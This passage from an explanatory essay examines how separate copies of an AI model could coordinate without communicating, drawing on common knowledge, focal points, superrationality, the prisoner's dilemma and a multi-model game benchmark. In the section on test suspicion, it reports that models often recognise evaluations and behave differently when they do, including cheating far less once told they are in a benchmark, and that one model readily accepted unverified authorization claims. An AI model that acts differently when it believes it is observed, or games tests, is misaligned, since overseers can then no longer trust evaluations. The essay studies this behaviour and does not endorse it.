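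In the first of two studies, 60 people read short stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one version, both are in their garden when two cars crash in front of them. In another, only Edward is there, and Sally hears from her roommate that Edward saw the crash. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward had various thoughts, from "a car crash just happened" to thoughts with six layers, about what Sally knows that he knows that she knows.

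When the event was public, participants' average certainty was 88 per cent for the event itself, 76 per cent for two layers, 74 per cent for four and 73 per cent for six. Participants also read an 18-layer sentence, which nobody could follow, and were asked whether Edward would have reason to believe it. After a public event, 63 per cent said yes, compared with 23 per cent when only one of the two characters knew that the other was aware of it. In the second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who see someone spill coffee. After a public spill, 90 per cent accepted the 18-layer sentence, compared with 18 per cent when each guard saw the spill without seeing the other.

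People also became less certain as the layers increased, even after public events, when their certainty should have stayed the same. They credited the characters with layers of belief that the story gave no basis for. In the private version of the coffee spill, their average certainty about such beliefs was between 30 and 36 per cent, when it should have been close to zero. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study, and the third spotted it.

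The studies measured what people think others believe, and did not test whether those judgements lead to coordination. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people imagined a hunt that succeeds only if two hunters turn up. Participants were more willing to join after a public smoke signal than after a chain of private messages. But a public signal could produce this effect directly, without any reasoning about layers of belief. Coral has evolved to release its eggs and sperm at the full moon without such reasoning.

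## What separate deployments can know in common

Isolated copies exchange no messages, so anything they know in common must come from before they were separated or from something outside that they can all observe. Halpern and Moses take these two routes from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall. A group can have common knowledge of a fact because its members belong to a community in which everyone knows it, as licensed drivers know what a red traffic light means. A group can also have common knowledge of an event because its members were present together when it happened, as the children are when their father speaks. For computers, the first route corresponds to information that every machine is certain to have before it joins the system.

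### What training gives every copy

All copies have the same weights, so anything the model learned in training is available to each of them, including general facts and any conventions the developer chose to teach. Suppose the developer trained the model to break ties between equally good places by alphabetical order. Both depot agents would then go to North. If the rule worked in every possible context, it would be common knowledge in Halpern and Moses's sense that both agents go there, even if neither copy had reasoned about the other.

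Training also produces habits that nobody planned. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a project in which 30 agents running on one model started work on a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their new branch (a separate line of work on the code). Two random agents would have agreed at least 35 per cent of the time (18/30 × 17/29), although they could have used almost any name. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in ordinary use, where their contexts differ.

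A copy can share a habit with the others without being able to use it to predict them. Nobody can measure a model's habits until the model exists, so the text collected to train it cannot describe them. Anthropic published the branch-name result in August 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September, gives June as the end of those models' knowledge, so even a model released the month after the result could not have learned about the habit from its training data.

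The same limit applies to every other recent fact. A copy of Fable 5.1 can get news from July only through its context, and another copy's context may not include it. Copies with identical weights can also have different restrictions. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same network, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, so only Mythos could follow a convention that called for such work.

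A copy may also fail to recall something the model learned. Anthropic found that, on factual questions without reference material, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, one copy can recall a fact when another does not. Suppose each depot agent independently recalls the alphabetical rule in 90 per cent of runs and otherwise picks one of the two depots at random. Both recall the rule in 81 per cent of runs, and they meet by chance in half of the other 19 per cent, so they meet in 81 + 19/2 = 90.5 per cent of runs.

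However, a copy cannot learn from training who is on the other side. A driver can assume that an oncoming driver has a licence, but the manufacturer's copy has no grounds to assume that the haulier uses the same model rather than an older version or a human dispatcher. That information has to be in its context.

### A sentence in the instructions

Sinishaw and colleagues told each model that its counterparts were running the same model. Instructions could go further. Suppose both depot agents have a system prompt that begins, "Every copy involved in this delivery has received this text. If the link fails, go to North."

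If the text is true, and it is common knowledge that the copies trust it, the text works like the father's announcement. Each copy learns from the first sentence that the other has the text, and every further level of knowledge follows.

But the manufacturer's copy would have the same text even if the haulier's staff had forgotten to install it in theirs. Halpern and Moses prove that if even one member of a group has the same information in two situations, a fact is common knowledge in both or in neither. When only the manufacturer's copy has the text, "both copies have the text" is false, so it can't be common knowledge. That means it isn't common knowledge when both copies do have the text either.

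The firms could solve this by ruling out the bad case, for example with software that starts neither copy until both have the same instructions. The software would then provide the guarantee, and the sentence would only inform the copies about it.

The copies can coordinate in the depot game without a guarantee that both have the text. Suppose that when one copy has it, the other has it too in 90 per cent of cases, and both estimate this correctly. Then whenever both have the text, that fact is common 0.9-belief. This is well above the game's threshold of one-half, so both should go to North.

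Their estimate may be wrong, though, and a copy has little to check it against. Anthropic tested how Claude models handle unreliable sources by having a listener make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the listener got no warning. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. The listener could catch the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped, whereas the depot agent has only one report about the other company's instructions.

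Models also differ in how much they trust such statements. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it cannot verify. A more trusting model would coordinate better when the sentence about the other copy is true, but it would also be easier to mislead with a false one.

### Suspicion that the situation is a test

A copy may doubt that the scenario is real, because developers often test models in invented situations and a delivery with a broken link could easily be one. If so, there may be no pallet or second copy, and the instructions about them carry less weight. Even a copy without doubts has to consider whether the other copy has them.

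Developers have reported such suspicions for some time. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted an early case from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results for three groups of extreme scenarios because the model had so often voiced awareness that they were tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more often than earlier models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates "significant, and not always verbalized", so counting what models write down misses some cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the awareness may be more common than the company believes.

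For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also examined activity inside the network. A judge scored each record of a test conversation from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of records, against 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives almost no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The records come from tests, so they do not show how often a copy would doubt a real delivery.

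*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that placed models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, an added opening line identified the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53. Peralice calls these results very tentative. If they hold, two copies of Fable 5.2 could behave quite differently because only one had a reason to suspect a test.

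Both a model's instructions and its own reasoning can be wrong about whether a situation is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in a separate incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that real people were simulated.

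Suspecting a test does not harm coordination if it leaves the choice of depot unchanged. Suppose instead that each copy independently suspects a test 40 per cent of the time and then ignores its instructions and picks a depot at random. Both copies follow the instructions in 36 per cent of cases and meet. In the other 64 per cent they meet half the time, so they meet in 68 per cent of cases overall. In its constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Copies that always did so would meet every time.

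### Public events

A public announcement could give copies new information after training. Suppose the highways authority posts a notice at noon that the road to South will be slow that afternoon. A copy with a search tool can find the notice and conclude that North is better. But it doesn't know whether the other copy has a search tool or has used it since noon. Both copies may have read the notice without either knowing that the other has, like the students who each found out separately that their teacher would be late.

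The muddy children can see one another listening to their father, but a reader of a public web page cannot see who else has read it.

Copies may also look in a shared store too early. The GPT-6 Astra agents that Abrahamsson and colleagues left without a reminder failed because they looked there at the first step but almost never after a partner had written something.

The notice can work like the father's announcement only if both copies have instructions to read the same page at the same set time, and each knows that the other has those instructions. The copies then learn the news from the notice, but they still depend on their instructions to know that the news is public.

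### A shared signal and a rule for using it

A public event can help even if it is unrelated to the depots. Suppose the manufacturer now prefers to meet at North and the haulier at South.

| | Haulier: North | Haulier: South |
|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer: North** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Manufacturer: South** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Sinishaw and colleagues use the same payoffs to explain what agents can expect if they choose randomly and independently. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, the manufacturer's agent goes to North with probability 0.6 and the haulier's with probability 0.4. The haulier's agent then gains an average of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 at North and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 at South, so it cannot do better by changing its probabilities. The same is true of the manufacturer's agent. The two agents meet 48 per cent of the time and gain an average of 1.2 each.

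Suppose both agents can see the same coin toss and follow the rule "heads North, tails South". They always meet, and each gains 3 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 2.5. Neither gains by breaking the rule, because an agent that goes to the other depot gets nothing. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. In such an equilibrium, each player's choice depends on a signal, and no player can gain by breaking the rule while the others follow it.

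The coin shares the gain equally, which makes the rule easier for two firms to accept. It doesn't increase the total gain, because the agents would also gain 5 in total (3 and 2) if both always went to North.

Without a coin or a fixed choice, copies can do worse than chance. Sinishaw and colleagues tested 13 models on games of this kind, using a scale where 0 is the result of independent mixing, 1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. In the depot version, that would mean the copies met only about 6 per cent of the time. This would happen if each copy nearly always went to the depot its own firm preferred.

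Agreeing on the rule is harder than finding a signal. With one coin and two depots, there are four possible rules: always North, always South, "heads North, tails South" and the reverse. A six-sided die allows 2⁶ = 64. If each agent picks one of the four coin rules at random, they meet half the time, as they would by picking depots at random. Choosing a rule is also a matching game, and the coin helps only once the agents have solved it. They also have many signals to choose from, including the date, the temperature and the last digit of a share price.

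The firms can settle this in advance by putting the same rule in both sets of instructions, or the developer can teach it in training. The agents can then reuse the rule. Anthropic describes a case in which agents without an agreed rule managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with automated requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests. A clock would have let the agents take turns only if they had agreed on the order. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on such protocols, but isolated copies can't use one because they have no way to communicate.

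### Restarting in the same minute

Suppose two maintenance agents at different companies look after servers that hold the same records. The servers must restart in the same minute or the records will no longer match. If each agent picked one of the day's 1,440 minutes at random, their chance of picking the same one would be 1 in 1,440. If both have the rule "restart at 02:00 UTC on the first Sunday of the month", they need only a calendar and reasonably accurate clocks.

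Suppose a server takes up to 20 seconds to begin restarting after the command. Timing the command for exactly 02:00:00 is risky, because a slightly fast clock could trigger the restart in the previous minute. The rule should therefore specify 02:00:20. If each clock is within ε seconds of the correct time, each restart begins between 02:00:20 − ε and 02:00:40 + ε. Both restarts begin within the same minute if ε is less than 20, so the two clocks can be almost 40 seconds apart. Computers that set their clocks over the internet are normally much more accurate than this. But the agents should give the command to a scheduling program beforehand, because a model that begins reasoning at 02:00 may take more than a minute to finish.

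A rule that depends on a public notice is more likely to fail. Suppose the agents must restart at 02:00 UTC on the first Sunday after the supplier announces an update, and the announcement appears at 23:30 UTC on a Saturday in January, when it is already Sunday in Paris. An agent that uses UTC will restart two and a half hours later, while one that takes the date from a Paris clock will wait until the following Sunday. An agent can also miss the announcement. If two agents each independently have a 99 per cent chance of seeing it in time, then in about 2 per cent of cases exactly one will restart. The monthly rule avoids both problems but can delay an update by up to five weeks.

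## From shared reasoning to the same choice

If two agents have the same rule in their instructions, neither needs to reason about the other. Copies without such a rule may still know that they are copies, and the symmetry argument uses that fact to tell a copy what to choose. From the copy's own point of view, it goes like this:

1. The other copy uses the same procedure as I do.
2. It has the same inputs.
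3. So it will choose as I do.
4. So the only possible outcomes are those in which we choose alike.
5. So I should make the choice that leads to the best of those outcomes.

Separate deployments often fail the second condition, but suppose for now that they meet it. Suppose also that the road to North has improved, so both firms gain more by meeting there.

| | Haulier: North | Haulier: South |
|---|---|---|
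| **Manufacturer: North** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Manufacturer: South** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Meeting at North and meeting at South are both Nash equilibria, since in either case neither agent could gain by changing its choice alone. Looking for the best reply to the other's choice therefore doesn't settle where to go. By the symmetry argument, the copies can't end up at different depots, so each copy is in effect choosing between a payoff of 2 at North and 1 at South, and it should go to North.

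Few people would dispute the last step, because a copy that expects the other at North gains by going there too. But the argument doesn't determine which depot to choose in the original depot game, where meeting at either depot is worth 1. In that game, the copies need some feature that makes one depot stand out.

### The twins' dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, uses these payoffs, in dollars:

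| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **I cooperate** | 3 each | 0 for me, 5 for the other |
| **I defect** | 5 for me, 0 for the other | 1 each |

If the other player cooperates, I get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, I get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so two players who reason this way get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

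Now suppose the players are two copies with identical contexts. By the symmetry argument, they will make the same choice, so they will get 3 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect. The argument concludes that a copy should cooperate. Here the last step is controversial, because cooperating is not a best reply to a copy that is expected to cooperate: defecting would yield 5.

Step 4 also assumes that chance plays no part. If both copies independently cooperate with probability p, each expects to get

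3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

This rises throughout the range from p = 0 to p = 1, so cooperating with certainty is still best. A large enough reward for defecting alone would change that. If a lone defector got 10 instead of 5, the expected gain would be 1 + 8p − 6p², which is highest at p = 2/3. Each copy would then expect about 3.67, more than the 3 it gets from cooperating with certainty.

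### Superrationality

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, tried the prisoner's dilemma on twenty friends in 1983. He asked each for one choice, made without consulting anyone, and played that choice against all nineteen others. Each friend would have won $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and won $43 each, and the six who cooperated won $15 each.

Hofstadter had hoped that everyone would cooperate. He argued that if reasoning alone determines the answer, all perfect reasoners must reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren in different counties will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. The players should therefore ask only which choice is better if everyone makes it. He calls players superrational if they reason this way, rely on one another to do so, rely on one another's reliance, and so on through the same endless levels as common knowledge.

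One friend, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the problem but defected, because his choice could not affect anyone else's. Hofstadter agrees, and imagines the other players' answers already sealed in envelopes. When a child corrects her answer from 49 to 39, the correction doesn't change what the other children have written, but it changes what she expects them to have written. In the same way, a player persuaded to cooperate should now expect to find cooperation in the envelopes.

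The comparison with arithmetic supports step 3, that the players will choose alike, but it doesn't show which choice they will make. If the correct answer is to defect, all perfect reasoners will defect and get $19 each. Hofstadter also needs step 5, the claim that a player can find the correct answer by comparing a world where everyone cooperates with one where everyone defects. His friends disputed this step.

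Another friend, the mathematician Bob Wolf, invented a game that tests the earlier steps instead. Each of twenty people can press a button for a guaranteed $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is the best choice when all the others hold back, so step 5 is not a problem. But Wolf said he would press, because he doubted that all nineteen others would hold back.

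A player should hold back only if the chance that all nineteen others do so is above 10 per cent. If each of them independently holds back with probability q, then q¹⁹ must be above 0.1, so q must be above about 0.886. Hofstadter worries that doubt could grow among similar people, because a player who wavers slightly must assume that the others are wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. He calls this reverberant doubt and thinks it would affect quick reasoners most.

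### A copy as a predictor

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) connects the dilemma to a puzzle about prediction. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the closed box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

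Lewis rewrites the dilemma with the sums from Newcomb's problem. Each prisoner can defect by taking $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if the other does not take the thousand. One prisoner's choice then serves as the prediction of the other's. Nobody has to make the prediction in advance, or even think of it as one. Some process outside a prisoner's control only has to tend to match that prisoner's choice, and the best such process is a replica of the prisoner in a replica of the situation. Lewis meant other people, flesh-and-blood duplicates and even scale models, but a second copy of an AI model with the same context fits his description better than any person could.

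The replica doesn't have to match my choice very reliably. Let a be the probability that the other declines if I decline, and b the probability that it takes the thousand if I do. Declining is worth 1,000,000a on average, and taking is worth 1,000,000(1 − b) + 1,000. Declining is therefore better on average when a + b is above 1.001, so the average of a and b only has to exceed 0.5005. With Hofstadter's payoffs, where a and b are the probabilities that the other matches my cooperation or defection, cooperating is better on average when 3a > 5(1 − b) + b. If a and b are equal, both must exceed 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

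Two copies can agree more often than that and still lack reason to cooperate, because a and b measure how much one copy's choice reveals about the other's. Suppose a copy knows that each of them cooperates independently with probability 0.9. They agree 82 per cent of the time, but the copy's own choice is no evidence about the other's, so it expects 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting. If the copy instead considers every value of that probability equally likely, its own choice becomes evidence, and a and b are both 2/3. That is still slightly too low for Hofstadter's payoffs, though more than enough for Lewis's. a and b approach 1 only if the copy believes that the model nearly always gives the same answer in this context.

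This way of calculating, which treats one's own choice as evidence about everything else, is called evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can cause. Lewis favors the causal theory and would take the thousand however sure he was that the other prisoner would do the same. He can't affect the other prisoner's decision, and taking the money leaves him $1,000 richer whatever that decision is.

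Leslie (1991) replies by imagining an exact double in the other half of the universe. If he throws a stone, the double is certain to throw one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the second throw and considers it as good as true causation for making sure something gets done. His example suits a program better than a person, because two copies with identical contexts and no randomness can't choose differently. But Lewis has already allowed for certainty and still takes the thousand, so a more exact double will not change his mind.

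The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that philosophers still defend both sides, and that some reject Lewis's claim that the two puzzles are the same. It also mentions experiments in which real twins cooperated more often than strangers, though apparently not because they followed the symmetry argument.

### Is it still a dilemma?

The game theorist Ken Binmore objects to an earlier step in the argument. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he considers the analysis of the dilemma trivial and the attempts to refute it fallacious. He calls the symmetry argument the fallacy of the twins. By definition, the two players in a prisoner's dilemma choose independently. If Bob must do whatever Alice does, there is only one player, who should prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1, but that is a different game. If Bob is a second rational player, he will not match whatever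 Alice does, because one of his two choices is irrational and he won't make it.

The forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* replies that the players only need to make decisions about the dilemma in the same way, so differences in height or hair colour don't matter. According to the post, two rational players do decide in the same way. This is a strong assumption about people, but for two copies with the same context it follows from their having the same weights.

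Binmore's objection also depends on what "independently" means. Neither copy affects the other, but seeing one's choice would still tell you something about the other's. If the dilemma rules out that kind of dependence too, the copies aren't playing it, and the case for defecting in it doesn't automatically apply to them.

His point about irrational choices is harder to answer. With no randomness, the model gives only one answer in this context, so one of the two outcomes that a copy compares in step 5 could never have happened. Hofstadter could reply that the schoolgirl is in the same position before she finishes dividing, when she considers both 49 and 39, but she doesn't pick the answer she would prefer everyone to get.

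A developer that trains the model doesn't have this difficulty, because it can choose one policy for all copies. If it wants them to do well when they play each other, it should train them to cooperate. The encyclopedia likewise describes some strategies as more convincing as designs for an agent than as moves a player chooses during the game.

Binmore accepts this kind of reasoning in matching games, where he agrees that what everybody else is doing can be a very good reason for doing the same thing.

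This dispute doesn't arise for the muddy children, because they act together as a by-product of learning facts. Anne answers yes because she has mud on her forehead, which was true before anyone began to reason. She uses Bill's reasoning to interpret an answer he has already given, and she doesn't have to ask which joint outcome would be best.

### Predicting a copy by consulting oneself

Suppose each copy first predicts what the other will do and then chooses the best reply. To predict the other's choice, a copy has to work through the other's reasoning, which begins with a prediction of the first copy's choice. To complete that step, it must work through its own reasoning again, and so on. It can finish the prediction only once it has made its own choice, when it no longer needs the prediction.

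This can be a practical problem for ordinary programs. The encyclopedia describes two programs that read each other's code, each designed to work out the other's move and do the opposite. They would probably loop forever and never move.

People usually stop early and use their first inclination as the prediction. Scott Buresh, one of Hofstadter's friends, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed he was typical and predicted that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate. He then worked out that he would earn more by defecting, and defected. Six people did cooperate, but if everyone had reasoned as Buresh did, including the final calculation, nobody would have cooperated and his prediction would have been wrong.

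In the depot game, stopping early does no harm. A copy that leans towards North predicts that the other does too, so its best reply is to go to North. The prediction still holds because the copy has no reason to abandon the inclination it was based on. But if both search robots lean towards east, each predicts that the other will go east and switches to west, which gives both a reason to switch back.

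Superrational players avoid the regress by not predicting anything first. They compare the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike and pick the best.

### How well models predict themselves

A copy could also escape the regress if it reliably knew how the model behaves, but the evidence that it does is weak. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models whether they would give in to pushback, misuse a tool or lie under pressure, then compared the answers with the models' actual behaviour. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. But asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Frontier models showed no clear advantage.

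The errors were also biased, with models predicting less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic agent. If that bias extends to games, a copy would overestimate how often the other copy cooperates.

Training can improve self-prediction. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could. This suggests that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer can't use. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no sign of privileged access in a similar test. Training made Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct much better at predicting how changes to a prompt would alter their answers, but each model learned to predict the other equally well from the same data.

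Other results are more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers helped observers predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features of a choice. In separate contexts, the models then reported weights that had a correlation of about 0.5 with the trained ones, while untrained models' guesses were unrelated to them. The training may simply have taught the models a fact about themselves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed.

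Copies may not need privileged access to coordinate, though, because similarity is enough. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the finding that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, which could explain why they are best at predicting themselves. A copy that has the other's context can also make the choice instead of describing what it would do. Its answer is then one draw from the same probabilities as the other copy's answer, so it is better evidence of that copy's choice than the self-descriptions that Blandfort and Pawar tested.

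Those researchers also found that fine-tuning a model on its own record changed the behaviour the model was learning to predict, which is the same problem Buresh had with his forecast.

### Agreeing on actions

If copies have different information, shared reasoning may lead them to different choices, but a theorem limits what they can know about the difference. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same probabilities can't have common knowledge that they now assign different probabilities to an event. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) notes that they can still know that they disagree, as long as the disagreement isn't common knowledge.

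In the 1980s, Jonathan Cave and Michael Bacharach extended the result from probabilities to actions. *Agreeing on Decisions* (Tarbush, 2013) presents Bacharach's version with two conditions. The agents must be like-minded, so that they would act alike on the same information. Their shared decision rule must also be consistent, meaning that if it gives the same action for each of several non-overlapping sets of possible worlds, it gives that action for all those worlds taken together. If you would do the same thing whichever of several reports you received, you should do it without a report. Agents who meet both conditions can't have common knowledge that they are taking different actions.

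To see why, let T be the set of all worlds that can be reached from the actual one in any number of steps, where each step joins two worlds that some agent can't tell apart. Suppose it is common knowledge that the manufacturer's copy does x and the haulier's does y. Then the manufacturer's copy does x in every world in T. T divides exactly into sets of worlds that this copy can't tell apart, and the rule gives x for each set, so by the consistency condition it gives x for T. By the same argument for the haulier's copy, the rule gives y for T. Since one rule can't give two answers for T, x and y are the same.

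van der Meyden, in *Common Knowledge and Agreement*, gives an example of a suitable rule: choose the action whose worst possible result is best. This rule is for choices whose results don't depend on what the other agent does. Suppose each copy must decide whether to send out its own firm's lorries today. Waiting is always worth 2, and the value of going depends on the weather.

| Value of going | Calm | Windy |
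|---|---|---|
| **Dry** | 5 | 3 |
| **Wet** | 3 | 0 |

The manufacturer's copy has only a rain report, and the haulier's has only a wind report. The day is dry and windy. The manufacturer's copy is sure of getting at least 3 if it sends its lorries, so it sends them. The haulier's copy could get 0 if it sends its own, so it waits. Their actions differ, but this isn't common knowledge, because the manufacturer's copy can't rule out that the day is calm and the haulier's lorries are going too. If both copies announced their decisions, each could work out both the rain and the wind, and the haulier's copy would then send its lorries.

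The result can fail for a cautious rule such as "send the lorries if you know the exact weather and it's good enough, otherwise ask a person". Suppose it is common knowledge that the day is dry and that only the manufacturer's copy has a wind report. That copy sends its lorries whether the day is calm or windy, while the haulier's copy, which doesn't know the wind, asks a person. It is then common knowledge that the copies choose differently, although they use the same rule. Language models may well become more cautious when they have less information, so it isn't safe to assume that they satisfy the consistency condition.

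Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum raised a different objection, that the proof applies the rule to information the agent could never have in the formal model, such as what a haulier's copy would know without a wind report. Tarbush tries to answer this by adding imaginary situations and asking what the agent would do if it knew less. With a language model, anyone can create such a situation by deleting the report from the context and running the model again.

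The theorem is a problem for agents who need to act differently. Van der Meyden applies it to a buyer and a seller, who can't have common knowledge that one is about to buy and the other to sell if both use the same suitable rule. Likewise, the two search robots couldn't have common knowledge that one is going east and the other west unless their rules differed, for example by treating robot A and robot B differently.

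### Thirteen models and their copies

In a McGill University benchmark published in August 2026, Sinishaw and colleagues tested how copies of a model behave in practice. They ran about 53,000 one-shot games with two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and 11 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The copies could not communicate. Each received the payoffs and was told to maximize its own reward, and all it knew about its counterparts was that they were running the same model.

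In the two-player games, each copy had between two and ten options and gave a probability for each. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate a, the two players' expected total payoff. They compared it with N, the total in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. With O as the highest total in the payoff table and W as the lowest, the score was:

- (a − N)/(O − N) if a was at least N
- (a − N)/(N − W) if a was lower

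Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for the equilibrium. In the original depot game, the equilibrium total (N) is 1, which is what two agents choosing at random would expect. The best total (O) is 2 and the worst (W) is 0. Two copies that each choose North with a probability of 0.9 would meet 82 per cent of the time, giving an expected total of 1.64 and a score of 0.64. The researchers rotated the labels of the options so that a preference for the first one listed would not look like coordination.

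Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. The table shows the results for the other models.

| Type of game | Payoffs | GPT-5.6 Luna | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Both gain by choosing the same option | 0.86 to 1.00 | The best came close to the commercial models |
| Stag hunt | Cooperating together pays most, but is risky | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.7 to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B |
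| Public goods | Both share the benefit of a costly contribution | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.7 to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting always pays more, but both lose by it | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.65 |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match, but on different options | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mixed, some strongly negative |
| Chicken | Each wants to hold firm, but both doing so is worst | 0.86 to 1.00 | −0.21 to 0.76, mostly near 0 |
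| Differing | Both gain by choosing different options | 0.86 to 1.00 | Several below −0.5 |

The number of options made little difference. Larger open models didn't consistently score higher. DeepSeek-R1 14B, the largest, had lower averages than Mistral 7B.

Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that models can partly exploit the knowledge that they are playing a copy, mainly when they need to make matching choices. The matching scores are consistent with this, but shared habits could also explain them, because the benchmark did not test the models without that knowledge.

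Scores in the prisoner's dilemma are even harder to interpret. With Hofstadter's payoffs, two players who each cooperated with probability one-half would expect a total of 4.5. On a scale where the equilibrium total of 2 scores 0 and the best total of 6 scores 1, they would score 0.63 without any reasoning about each other. Most of the open models scored about that or lower. The benchmark used different payoffs, but players in this game still need only some willingness to cooperate to get a positive score.

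GPT-5.6 Luna's high score in differing games is also surprising because, with two options, two runs of the same function on the same input can differ at most half the time on average, the rate for random choice. Something must have distinguished the copies for them to score higher. The researchers describe the copies' information as symmetric, but had them play as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts showed those numbers, the copies could have used them to choose different options.

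The remaining games had two teams of two or three copies each. The researchers left out the two commercial models because of the cost. With two options per copy, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B did best overall, but both scored only 0.13 in the matching game, where teams gained when similar shares of their members chose each option. Eight of the other nine models scored below the equilibrium in that game. Every model scored above the equilibrium in threshold games, which reward both teams if enough members of each choose the required option.

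With three options, scores fell below the equilibrium in most games. Gemma 4 e4B's score in the matching game dropped from 0.13 to −0.12. Scores remained clearly positive only in threshold games, and only for the same two leading models, Gemma 4 e4B (0.24) and DeepSeek-R1 14B (0.21).

Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that scores fell because the number of combinations grew. A team of three can split between two options in four ways and among three options in ten, and each copy has to estimate how its teammates will split. But the team games also had different payoffs from the two-player games, so group size alone does not explain the fall. The results also do not show how the two strongest models would have done in teams.

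## Choosing the same option among equals

The symmetry argument doesn't help two copies choose a depot in the original depot game, where meeting at either one has the same payoff. Swapping the depots' names leaves the payoff table unchanged, so a rule that uses only the payoffs must choose each depot with probability one-half.

Ballestero and colleagues prove this for any number of options. If players ignore the options' names and their own names, they can only choose uniformly at random. Neither better logic nor certainty that the other player is a copy improves on this. To beat chance, the copies must use something other than the payoffs, such as a name, a position in a list or a reputation.

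People readily choose the same option among equals. Thomas Schelling asked a group of students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The booth's only advantage over thousands of other places is that each person can expect the other to think of it. An option that stands out in this way is called a focal point.

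### Habit, prediction and matching rules

Suppose there are four equally good depots, called North, South, East and Riverside, and both firms' agents run on a model that tends to say "North" when nothing depends on the answer. The copies could meet in several ways:

- By habit: both go to North because both favour it, and neither has to consider the other.
- By prediction: each guesses which depot the other favours and goes there. If the guesses are right, they also meet at North.
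- By a matching rule: each looks for the depot that a rule would single out for anyone trying to match. Riverside is the only name that isn't a compass direction, so both may go there although neither favours it.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguished these as primary, secondary and Schelling salience. A matching rule can work even between players with different habits, as long as both find the same rule. But "first in the alphabet" is also a rule, and it selects East.

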